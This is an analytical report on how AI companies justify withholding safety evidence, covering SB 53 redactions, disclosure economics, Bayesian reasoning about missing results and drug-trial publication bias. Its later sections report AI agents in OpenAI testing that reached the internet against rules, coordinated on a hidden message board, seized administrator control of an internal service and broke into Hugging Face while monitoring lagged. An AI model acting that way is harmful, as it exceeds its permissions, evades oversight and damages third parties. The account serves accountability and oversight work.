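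Companies can also argue that staff test more frankly when the results stay inside the company. An engineer who expects every failure to appear in the newspapers has a reason to choose easier tests or describe the failures vaguely. For the same reason, American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and NASA publishes the reports after removing the names. California's legislators made a similar choice about models that companies use internally. An early version of the state's AI safety bill would have made companies publish their risk assessments for these models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a later version required companies only to send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

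The need for frankness justifies less secrecy than it may seem to. NASA's reporting system protects the person who reports but still lets other pilots learn what went wrong. An AI company could likewise publish the number and type of failures without naming anyone or releasing the engineers' notes. Secrecy also removes one of the pressures to fix the problems that frank tests reveal.

Companies may have other incentives for secrecy that they would be less willing to state. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may keep its training data private to avoid copyright claims or accusations that it mishandled people's data. It may also be vague about which version of a model an evaluator tested, so that it can submit a safer version for testing and sell a more useful one. Bucknall and colleagues do not accuse any particular company of acting on these incentives.

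### Protecting the model and the test

Evaluators also need to keep some information secret. If a company sees the questions in advance, its next model may be trained on them, and a high score will then reflect memory instead of ability. Questions about biology or cyberattacks may also contain dangerous information. Bucknall and colleagues argue that outside evaluation needs to protect both parties, and that existing arrangements neglect the evaluator.

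They define the problem with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. A privacy problem exists when the two sets overlap:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

The evaluator likewise has private information, P_E, and the owner may require some information from the evaluator, R_M. If P_E ∩ R_M is also non-empty, the two parties have a *mutual privacy problem*. A company can withhold anything in P_M that lies outside R_E without weakening the evaluation. The disputes that matter concern the overlap between P_M and R_E, which can include a version of the model without safeguards, since evaluators need one to measure the most that the model can do.

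Sometimes the parties can reduce the amount of confidential information an evaluator needs. An evaluator needs to know that the model it tested is the one on sale, but the company may fear that fully describing the version would reveal how it built the model. Bucknall and his co-authors suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, so that the evaluator can check that two versions match without learning anything else about them.

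Hardware can help as well. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic supplied a model and the UK's AI Security Institute supplied biology questions and the code to run them. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, placed the model and the questions in a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a computer designed so that neither party can read what the other has put there. Anthropic could see the evaluation code but not the questions, and the institute could not see the model's weights. Each party could approve or refuse the computations. The evaluation took under two hours once everything was set up.

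This trial used questions that were already public and a public model, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by current standards. It therefore tested the procedure but not its security under pressure. The trial still weakens the common defence that outside tests would expose a company's weights. A company that refuses tests for this reason should explain why an enclave, or some simpler form of controlled access, would not work. An enclave is less useful for evidence that people have to read and interpret, such as internal records of how a company's research is going.

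### Four tests of a stated reason

When a company gives a reason for withholding something, a reader can ask:

1. Would a rival or an attacker learn anything usable from this item?
2. Have competitors published the same thing?
3. Could the company publish the conclusion without the method?
4. Who decides what stays secret, and can anyone appeal?

Suppose a company withholds two items about the filter described above. The first is a technical description of how the filter works. The second is its *pass rate*, the share of harmful requests it blocked in a test, which was 940 out of 1,000.

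| Test | Technical details of the filter | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Usable by a rival or attacker? | Yes, by both | Hardly |
| Published by competitors? | Usually only in outline | Similar figures, yes |
| Conclusion separable from the method? | Yes, the company can report how well the filter works | The figure is the conclusion |
| Who decides? | Usually the company | Usually the company |

Companies can reasonably withhold the details of a safety test, but the reasons they usually give don't justify withholding the pass rate. If the model is on sale, attackers can find out by trying whether repeated attempts work, and if only the company's staff can use it, outsiders have nothing to attack. This answers the objection that publishing the rate would encourage attackers to keep trying, even though at a 6% failure rate, 20 independent attempts would have about a 71% chance of at least one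 success (1 − 0.94²⁰). The company's customers and neighbours would learn most from the rate, because they are unlikely to run a thousand harmful requests themselves.

Some scores do deserve more protection. If a test shows that an unreleased model can do something no other model can, rivals learn that the goal is achievable, which may be worth a lot to them. A list of the 60 requests that got past the filter would also help attackers far more than the total does. A company could address the first concern by delaying publication of the score until it releases the model, and the second by withholding the list.

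The second test is useful because outsiders can apply it without seeing the withheld information. OpenAI published safety scores for its replies to users in distress, so a rival cannot easily claim that such scores are too sensitive to release. The test can be unfair to a company whose situation differs. A company with an unusual method has more to lose from describing it than one using the standard approach, and a leading company gives away more than one that is behind.

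METR's November study of Anthropic is a good example of the third test. Despite the redactions, METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds of material are missing. The separation was imperfect because some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. METR also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader who gets only the conclusion drawn from such evidence has to trust the evaluator's judgment as well as its honesty.

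The fourth test concerns procedure, and most companies do badly on it. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. If the company has the final say in those arguments, it is judging its own claim to confidentiality, but a law could give that decision to someone else.

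### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it and, when they release a new frontier model, publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Catastrophic risk is, broadly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

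*California § 22757.12* (2025) allows a developer to make redactions that are "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published document, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Embarrassment and fear of lawsuits are not permitted grounds, so a company that wants to hide a result for either reason would have to find another ground that fits. Trade secrecy is the broadest.

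Readers could learn a good deal from the required justification for a redaction, if it is specific. They could apply the first and third tests to "We removed two paragraphs on how our filter detects requests about pathogens, because they would help people evade it," but not to "We removed confidential business information." The section sets no minimum standard that would rule out the second justification. The law also requires only summaries of assessments and results, so a developer may be able to leave a pass rate out of the summary altogether and have no redaction to justify.

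SB 53, a California law, also forbids any frontier developer to make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about its management of that risk. It bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law makes an exception for good-faith statements, provided that they were also reasonable in the circumstances.

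Suppose a company announces, "Our tests found no sign that this model could help anyone build a biological weapon," and the model later turns out to be dangerous. If the tests were sound by the standards of the time and the staff believed the results, the exception protects the company. If the staff believed the statement but had overlooked an obvious failure in their own data, they acted in good faith but perhaps not reasonably, and the exception may not apply. If an executive had read a report of the failure before making the announcement, the company would struggle to claim good faith. The public statement is the same in all three cases and only the internal records distinguish them, so the attorney general may need this confidential evidence to prove that the statement broke the law.

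The maximum penalty of $1 million is modest for the largest companies. It is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, though a company may commit several violations and will also care about its reputation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. Separate provisions protect employees who report certain dangers.

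### Can anyone contest a redaction?

Two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53, the legal scholar Julius Hattingh criticised the bills then under discussion in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois. He objected in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025) that developers could redact whatever they considered necessary to protect their trade secrets, with no process for verifying or contesting the redactions. Because the definition of a trade secret is so broad, companies would often have an arguable claim, without having to prove it.

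Most of this criticism still applies to the enacted section of SB 53. The section contains no procedure for challenging a redaction and no exception for information that the public needs. It also does not give the attorney general an express right to ask for the unredacted document, a right Hattingh had found in the other three states' bills.

The criticism is a little too strong in one respect. The enacted text permits redactions that "are necessary", which is narrower than permitting those the developer thinks necessary. The attorney general could perhaps argue that an unnecessary redaction breaches a developer's duty to publish. The five-year rule should ensure that the original still exists if an investigator obtains a subpoena. But this would require a court dispute over one document, which an ordinary reader could not start.

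Hattingh proposed a rule that trade secrecy cannot justify withholding information the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks. Hattingh also proposed that developers submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the developer's side. Both ideas have precedents. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals let the government make companies defend their secrecy claims, and members of the public can petition for a challenge. Several states have comparable procedures for the chemicals used in fracking.

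A public-interest rule need not make a company publish its most valuable methods whenever they bear on safety, though a company could raise that objection. Hattingh's version would still allow redactions for public safety or national security, and the developer could look for another way to inform the public. For the filter, the rule would probably require the company to disclose the pass rate but not the technical details.

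In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law more hopefully, as one that relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and on government bodies to check the companies' claims. They call the law a first step and want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Government checks on redactions are still limited.

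### Alleged breaches and the case against OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the extra safeguards that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that internal experts agreed.

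The dispute is partly about the meaning of a public document, which anyone can read and argue about. The second half of OpenAI's defence depends on the judgment of its own staff, who had no definitive test. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

In September the Midas Project made a simpler accusation. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 promised to assign each new model a "risk tier" in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI had published no tiers for the major models it released after that, including GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). It had published assessments under a different framework that did not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. Anyone can check whether a system card contains the promised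 tier, so this accusation depends much less on confidential evidence than the earlier one.

By then California was investigating OpenAI over a more serious event. In July, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had reached the public internet during testing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called that a mistake. The law treated loss of control as a reportable incident only when it caused death or bodily injury. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

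The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September, and the state sued in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes and alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. A state can evidently pursue misleading reassurances under older laws as well as under SB 53.

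The state's complaint also alleges that OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with some publicly available information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI did tell the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's allegations. If they are accurate, even an investigator with a subpoena may first receive redacted documents and then need a judge's help to see the rest.

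### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no developer has had to defend a redaction under it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and Illinois laws, which also deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The New York bill that Hattingh examined allowed redactions for trade secrets, as California's did, but also let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request the unredacted framework. The bill did not require them to request it or set out what they could do if they disagreed with a redaction. It also prohibited knowingly false or materially misleading statements and omissions in the documents it required. New York later agreed amendments that brought the law closer to California's, so these provisions show what legislators first wanted but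 may not match the final wording.

The European Union distinguishes more sharply between what the regulator sees and what the public sees. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give their safety frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. The AI Act also allows fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in answer to a formal request. This arrangement does better than California's on the fourth test because an official can read what the company has removed. The public may see no more than in California, and has to trust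 the AI Office to notice when a removal hides something important.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

Another California AI transparency law, AB 2013, has no exception for trade secrets. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover, among other things, the data's sources, types and scale, and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material.

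Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block California's training data law. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that its training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids the government to take private property, which can include trade secrets, without compensation. xAI argued that forced disclosure would destroy its secrets and so amount to a taking. It also argued that the law was too vague and violated its freedom of speech.

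In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026), Hattingh analysed the trade-secret claim before any ruling. He accepted that xAI probably had valuable secrets about how to choose and process data, but doubted that a high-level summary would reveal them. For example, if xAI had invented a better way to filter its data, it could disclose that it filters the data and keep the method secret. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries under the same law. xAI's claim therefore looks weak on the first three tests, although outsiders cannot rule out that its data contain something unusual.

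Hattingh also gave xAI's side some credit. The public's interest in training data is less obvious than its interest in food ingredients, and disclosure to a regulator might satisfy part of it. The law also covers models released as far back as 2022, when companies could not have avoided the duty by staying out of the California market. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, but that preliminary decision left the constitutional question open.

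The answer may depend on what companies had reason to expect when they developed their secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could not freely publish pesticide data that Monsanto submitted under a promise of secrecy, but could publish data submitted after the law stopped promising it. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists because American law had traditionally let the companies keep them private, although, on Hattingh's account, nobody had explicitly promised them secrecy.

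Hattingh worries that the exemptions in laws such as SB 53 will give AI companies the same kind of expectation. If a state later decided that the public needed to see a safety-critical trade secret, the company could argue that the law had let it redact that information for years. A public-interest exception would be easier to defend if the state adopted it before companies came to rely on its absence.

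## How much withheld evidence should lower confidence

Disputes over trade secrets can last for years, and in the meantime readers have to decide how far to trust claims whose evidence they cannot see. They could judge a claim on the published evidence alone, or assume that the company is hiding something terrible. Economists have studied this problem since around 1980, mostly with sellers and investors in mind. In their models, the right response depends on what publication would cost the company and on whether it has any evidence to publish.

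### Why silence can mean the worst

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the number. The seller cannot lie but can stay silent. A rational buyer who hears nothing concludes the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. For the same reason, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, so the seller does best to state the true number.

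The argument also works for many companies at once. Suppose each has tested the safety of its model, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score, can publish it or stay silent, and wants the public to think its model is as safe as possible. If none publishes, the public assumes that each model scores the average, 50, so every company with a score above 50 gains by publishing. The remaining silent companies have scores between 0 and 50, with an average of 25, so those above 25 publish too. The average among silent companies falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and this process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until only a company with a score of zero has no reason to publish.

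Companies that foresee the process will publish at once. Lecture notes by Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, include a short proof that no other outcome is stable. Let P be the score that the public attributes to silent companies. A company publishes if its score is above P, so all the silent ones have scores of P or less, and their average is P/2. The public's estimate is correct only if

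P = P/2, so P = 0.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several facts to report, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. System cards are similar, since no company can report everything. If a company ran 20 comparable tests and reports five, with a lowest score of 80, a reader should assume the other 15 scores were 80 or below. If those scores were spread evenly from 0 to 80, they would average 40. But readers can reason this way only if they know the company ran 20 tests.

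These results depend on the strong assumptions that publishing is free, that the public can verify what a company publishes, and that everyone knows the company has the information. Grossman contrasts a claim about the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can check by counting, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. "Our model is safe" is closer to the doctor's claim. Milgrom acknowledges that in his main model the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Outsiders can rarely verify such a statement from an AI company.

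### When publishing is costly

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia published a model in which disclosure has a cost. Smith explains that this may be the expense of producing or verifying the information, or the harm a firm suffers when competitors learn it. Suppose that publishing costs every company the equivalent of 15 points. A company with a score of T then gets T − 15 if it publishes and the silent average if it does not. At the cut-off these are equal:

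T − 15 = T/2, so T = 30.

Companies with scores above 30 publish. The rest stay silent, and their average score is 15. A company with a score of 29 would get only 14 by publishing, so it does better by staying silent and getting the 15 that the public assigns to silent companies. A company with a score of 31 would get 16 by publishing, so it publishes.

In this example, the average score of silent companies equals the number of points a company would lose by publishing, as long as that loss is under 50. If a company would lose 5 points, the public should rate a silent company at 5, and if it would lose 40, at 40. When the loss is 50 or more, no company publishes, so the public learns nothing from silence. How much a reader should worry about a missing item therefore depends on how much the company would lose by publishing it. For a safety filter, a missing pass rate is a worse sign than a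 missing technical description, because the company would lose less by publishing the pass rate.

Smith notes that Verrecchia's model is commonly criticized for assuming that disclosure costs the same whatever the news. In practice, good news can cost more to reveal. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which another party, such as a potential competitor, is more likely to harm the firm after good news. In some outcomes of that model, the firm discloses only moderate results. An AI company might likewise hide a dismal result out of embarrassment and a spectacular one to avoid showing rivals what is possible, so its silence could mean either. Even the spectacular result might not reassure the public if what the AI model does so well is dangerous.

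### When there may be nothing to publish

The costs of disclosure cannot explain every case of withholding. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, outsiders do not know whether a manager has the information, and managers without it cannot prove they lack it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality tests are occasionally inconclusive. A seller who knows the product is poor says nothing, and buyers cannot tell this seller from one who learned nothing from the tests.

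Suppose that a fifth of the companies never ran the safety test, and that their models would have scored 50 on average, like everyone else's. Publishing is free again. Out of 100 companies, 20 are silent because they have no score. Of the other 80, those with scores below some cut-off T also stay silent. There are 0.8T of them, with an average score of T/2. The average for all the silent companies is

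(20 × 50 + 0.8T × T/2) / (20 + 0.8T).

A company exactly at the cut-off gets T by publishing and this average by staying silent, so the two must be equal. Multiplying out gives

1,000 + 0.4T² = 20T + 0.8T²

T² + 50T − 2,500 = 0

T = (−50 + √12,500) / 2 ≈ 31.

About 45 of the 100 companies disclose no score, and 25 of those are withholding a low one. The public rates all of them at 31, which is too low for most of the untested models and too high for the ones that did badly.

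How the public should rate a silent company depends a good deal on how many companies have not run the test. If only 5% had not, the rating should be about 18, and if half had not, about 41. Smith mentions a 2011 result showing that no other policy on what to publish would give the silent companies a lower average. A reader who is confident that a fifth of companies have no score can therefore treat 31 as a floor for that average, whatever the other companies choose to publish.

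Dye's manager may be blameless for having no information, but an AI company usually chooses whether to run a test. If a company has announced that its tests show a model to be safe, learning that it never ran the relevant test undermines the announcement just as a bad result would, because the company has no grounds for the claim, although the model may still be safe.

Smith suggests that the cost model fits cases where managers clearly have the information, such as when firms redact contracts they must file with the US securities regulator. Dye's model may suit drug development, where investors do not know when results will arrive. AI companies' reports contain both kinds of gap. A redacted passage proves that the material exists, so only the cost of publishing it can justify withholding it. If a system card does not mention a test, the company may never have run it. California's SB 53 requires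 developers to describe their redactions, which makes it harder for them to pass off a bad result as a test they never ran, at least in the documents the law covers.

### Bayes' rule for a missing result

The models assume that companies calculate their advantage precisely and that the public knows it. A reader can do without both assumptions by estimating how often companies publish good and bad results. Let G mean that a test went well and S that the company did not publish the result. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the test went well, given the silence:

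P(G | S) = P(S | G) × P(G) / [P(S | G) × P(G) + P(S | not G) × P(not G)]

P(G), the *prior*, is the reader's confidence that the result is good before considering the company's silence. P(S | G) is the probability that the company would stay silent about a good result, and P(S | not G) is the probability that it would stay silent about a bad one.

Suppose the prior is 70%, and companies publish 90% of good results and 20% of bad ones. They then withhold 10% of the good and 80% of the bad:

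0.10 × 0.70 / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.07 / 0.31 ≈ 0.23

In a hypothetical set of 100 tests, 70 went well and 30 went badly. Companies withheld seven of the good results and 24 of the bad ones. Only seven of the 31 withheld results were good, so learning that a result was withheld should lower a reader's confidence that the test went well from 70% to about 23%.

Now suppose that companies withhold half of the good results for sound reasons, such as security, and still publish a fifth of the bad ones. Then 35 good results and 24 bad ones are missing, and confidence falls only to 35/59, or about 59%. Security might also hold back some bad results that companies would otherwise have published. If it holds back good and bad results equally often, confidence falls to about 57%, which is only slightly lower.

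The next table shows the reader's confidence after the silence for several priors, on the assumption that companies withhold 80% of bad results throughout.

| Share of good results withheld | Prior 50% | Prior 70% | Prior 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 23% | 53% |
| 30% | 27% | 47% | 77% |
| 50% | 38% | 59% | 85% |
| 80% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

A reader has to estimate the prior, the share of good results that companies withhold, and the share of bad results that they withhold. The prior can come from results for earlier models or for similar models from other companies. The best guide to the share of good results withheld is what the company and its competitors normally publish. If they all publish a certain score, a company that had a good one would probably have published it too. It is particularly suspicious when a company stops reporting a test that it reported for its previous models.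 The share of bad results withheld is the hardest to estimate because outsiders learn about them only when something exposes them, so a sensible reader will try several values.

In the last row of the table, silence should not lower confidence, because companies withhold good and bad results equally often. A company could achieve this by deciding before a test to keep the result private whatever it is. Smith points out that firms in the cost model would prefer to commit to never disclosing, because disclosure costs them money and does not raise their price on average. But the company has to keep the commitment even when the news is good. A company that calls its failure rates confidential and then announces an unusually low one has no such policy, and readers may treat its other silences as evidence against it.

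A bad test result does not prove that a model is dangerous, so confidence in the reassurance should fall less than confidence that the test went well. A reader might believe the reassurance with 90% confidence if the test had gone well and 40% if it had gone badly. Before considering the silence, the reader's confidence in the reassurance is 75%. It falls to about 51% in the first example above and to about 70% in the one where sound reasons keep back half of the good results. Repeating the calculation for every missing number would be a mistake, because ten results in a report withheld for a single reason are not ten separate warnings.

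### How people react to silence

If everyone were as sceptical as the buyers in Grossman's model, companies would gain little by hiding results that they could publish for free. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with an experimental game in which a sender decides whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then has to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback.

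The senders, in other words, withheld bad news because they correctly expected to get away with it. A small change to the earlier example shows how trusting readers affect everyone else. Let half the public always assume that a silent company has an average score of 50, while the other half reasons correctly. Publishing is free and every company has a score. The cut-off is now

T = ½ × 50 + ½ × T/2, so T ≈ 33.

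A third of the companies stay silent, but almost all of them would have published if the whole public had been sceptical. The sceptical half of the public correctly estimates that the silent companies score about 17 on average, but it can't learn their individual scores.

Behavior in a simple game may not predict how regulators or investors act, and people who already distrust AI companies may well make the opposite mistake and assume that every redaction hides something damaging. The finding about feedback is still worrying, because readers of a system card seldom learn what a company left out and so have few chances to discover that they were too trusting.

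### What drug companies left out

Drug trials are one of the few fields where researchers have been able to count the missing results. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on antidepressants with what had appeared in journals. The files covered 74 trials of 12 drugs that the FDA had approved between 1987 and 2004, with 12,564 patients, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. A later review, *Shortcomings of Trials Assessing Antidepressants in the Management of Irritable Bowel Syndrome*, gives the breakdown:

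| FDA's reading of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that reading | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Not positive | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Someone who read only the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 51% of all the trials to be positive. Withholding accounts for only part of the difference. If every published article had agreed with the FDA, 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have appeared positive. The other 11 apparent successes came from articles that presented unfavourable trials as favourable.

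Bayes' rule can also be applied to the antidepressant counts. Companies left about 3% of the positive trials and 61% of the others unpublished. Before knowing whether a trial had been published, a reader should have put the chance that it was positive at 51%. Only one of the 23 unpublished trials was positive, so learning that a trial was unpublished should have lowered that estimate to about 4%.

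*Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* reports that antidepressants appeared 32% more effective in the published trials than in all the trials that companies had submitted to the FDA. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* found that withholding varied widely between drugs, with no fluoxetine trials missing from the literature but 67% of bupropion trials missing. Yet even fluoxetine looked about 10% less effective in the FDA's data, so publishing every trial had not removed the bias. The study also examined funnel plots, a standard graphical check for missing studies. The plots of the published data showed no visible asymmetry for any of the drugs, so journal readers who used this check would have found no sign of missing trials.

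*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* extended the comparison to 105 trials, including 31 of newer drugs. Companies had published 98% of the positive trials and 48% of the negative ones. Articles presented ten of the negative trials as positive by omitting unfavourable outcomes or switching the main outcome with a secondary one. Combined with the earlier counts, these figures imply that companies published 11 of the 16 negative trials of newer drugs, compared with 14 of the 36 in the original set. Publication habits can evidently change, so an old estimate may be unfair to a company that has become more open.

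### How far the drug case applies to AI

AI companies have much the same incentive as drug companies, and they largely decide which of their own tests the public sees. Even the results they publish may not be described fairly. Stein-Perlman complains that AI companies report worrying scores and then draw reassuring conclusions from them, much as the 11 antidepressant trials were presented as positive in print.

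The most important difference is that drug companies had to register in advance every trial they intended to use to obtain FDA approval, so Turner and colleagues knew which trials were missing. Nobody outside an AI company has a comparable list of its safety tests, and SB 53 does not require one. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what share of the bad results a company withholds, and they may not know that a particular test took place.

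Bad results are also harder to identify in AI than in drug trials. The FDA could compare each trial with a plan that named the main outcome beforehand. Many tests of AI models have no agreed pass mark, and a company that sets its own after seeing the score has less need to hide anything. Some results are bad for safety but good for business, since a model that can do something dangerous is often impressive. Companies in general also do not hide bad news as consistently as the theory predicts. Smith observes that managers often disclose it, perhaps to build a reputation for openness or to avoid lawsuits over delay. AI companies have similar reasons to publish unwelcome findings, and they sometimes do.

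On the other hand, AI companies have better reasons than drug companies to withhold results. Some AI test results could help an attacker or a rival, whereas a failed antidepressant trial would have been no use to an attacker and little use to a rival. Drug companies withheld 3% of positive trials, but AI companies probably withhold a larger share of favorable results for many kinds of evidence, though 3% may be about right for a simple pass rate.

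This difference changes the answer considerably. A reader with a prior of 70% who applied the antidepressant rates to a missing AI result would lower it to about 9%. If companies withhold half of their good results for sound reasons, and withhold bad ones as often as the drug companies did, the figure is about 66%. Raising the share of bad results withheld from 61% to 80% lowers it only to 59%. Finding out whether a company had a good reason to withhold a result is therefore usually more useful than estimating how often it withholds bad ones. A company could help by listing its safety tests before running them and then stating which results it had withheld and why. For most tests, such a list would reveal little to attackers or competitors.

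## What came out later: comparing claims with subsequent disclosures

A reader can learn how often a company withholds bad news only from cases in which the withheld facts later became public. These cases also supply the track record that Goldman considers perhaps the best evidence a novice can get. Several emerged in 2026, when AI agents left traces on other people's websites, a lawsuit put OpenAI's leaders and former directors under oath, and companies published accounts of their own accidents.

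For each case, it helps to note what the company said, what it left out, how the omitted facts became public, and whether the full story was better or worse than the first account. It also matters when the company learned those facts. If it knew and kept quiet, readers should trust its later silences less. Otherwise, they have no new reason to doubt its honesty, but its sincere reassurances may still be wrong because it has failed to notice what its own systems are doing.

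### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which led to California's investigation, is the best documented case. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop |
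| 5 July | After another alert, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service, and took the service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved and told Hugging Face |
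| 21 July | OpenAI announced the incident publicly |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff described the message board at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report |

OpenAI's announcement came five days after Hugging Face's. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by supporters of AI whistleblowers, faults the company for disclosing the incident only after its victim had. But OpenAI may not have known of its involvement much earlier. It says it went public one day after it found the connection. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, which suggests that it did not yet suspect its own agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, blames inadequate monitoring for the week in which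 OpenAI did not know of the connection.

By the end of August, the technical report had also revealed that OpenAI's staff saw three warnings in the seven weeks before the intrusion, which in July could have passed for a surprise. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* led with those warnings. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It added that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. If so, OpenAI's leaders may not have had all the relevant facts when they made the July announcement. Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, because METR and the research group Redwood Research, which reviewed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, looked only at events between 7 and 13 July.

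OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the warnings. It also disclosed evidence, highlighted by Axios, that its training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack. Outsiders could not easily have found that evidence. But Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company earlier the same week, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. A company gains little by hiding what investigators are likely to obtain anyway, so the report is weaker evidence of OpenAI's ordinary habits than an unprompted one would be.

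Forlini points out that OpenAI still did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, and did not answer a question about it. The report also contained no code and left out the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at Black Hat. Hugging Face's account of the attack, published on 29 July, was a few pages shorter but included lines of code and evidence from its systems. The prompt is the most puzzling omission because the test comes with standard templates that companies may use or adapt, so the wording is unlikely to be a valuable secret. Readers also need the prompt to judge whether the instructions encouraged the agents to cheat.

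### The incidents that came out in September

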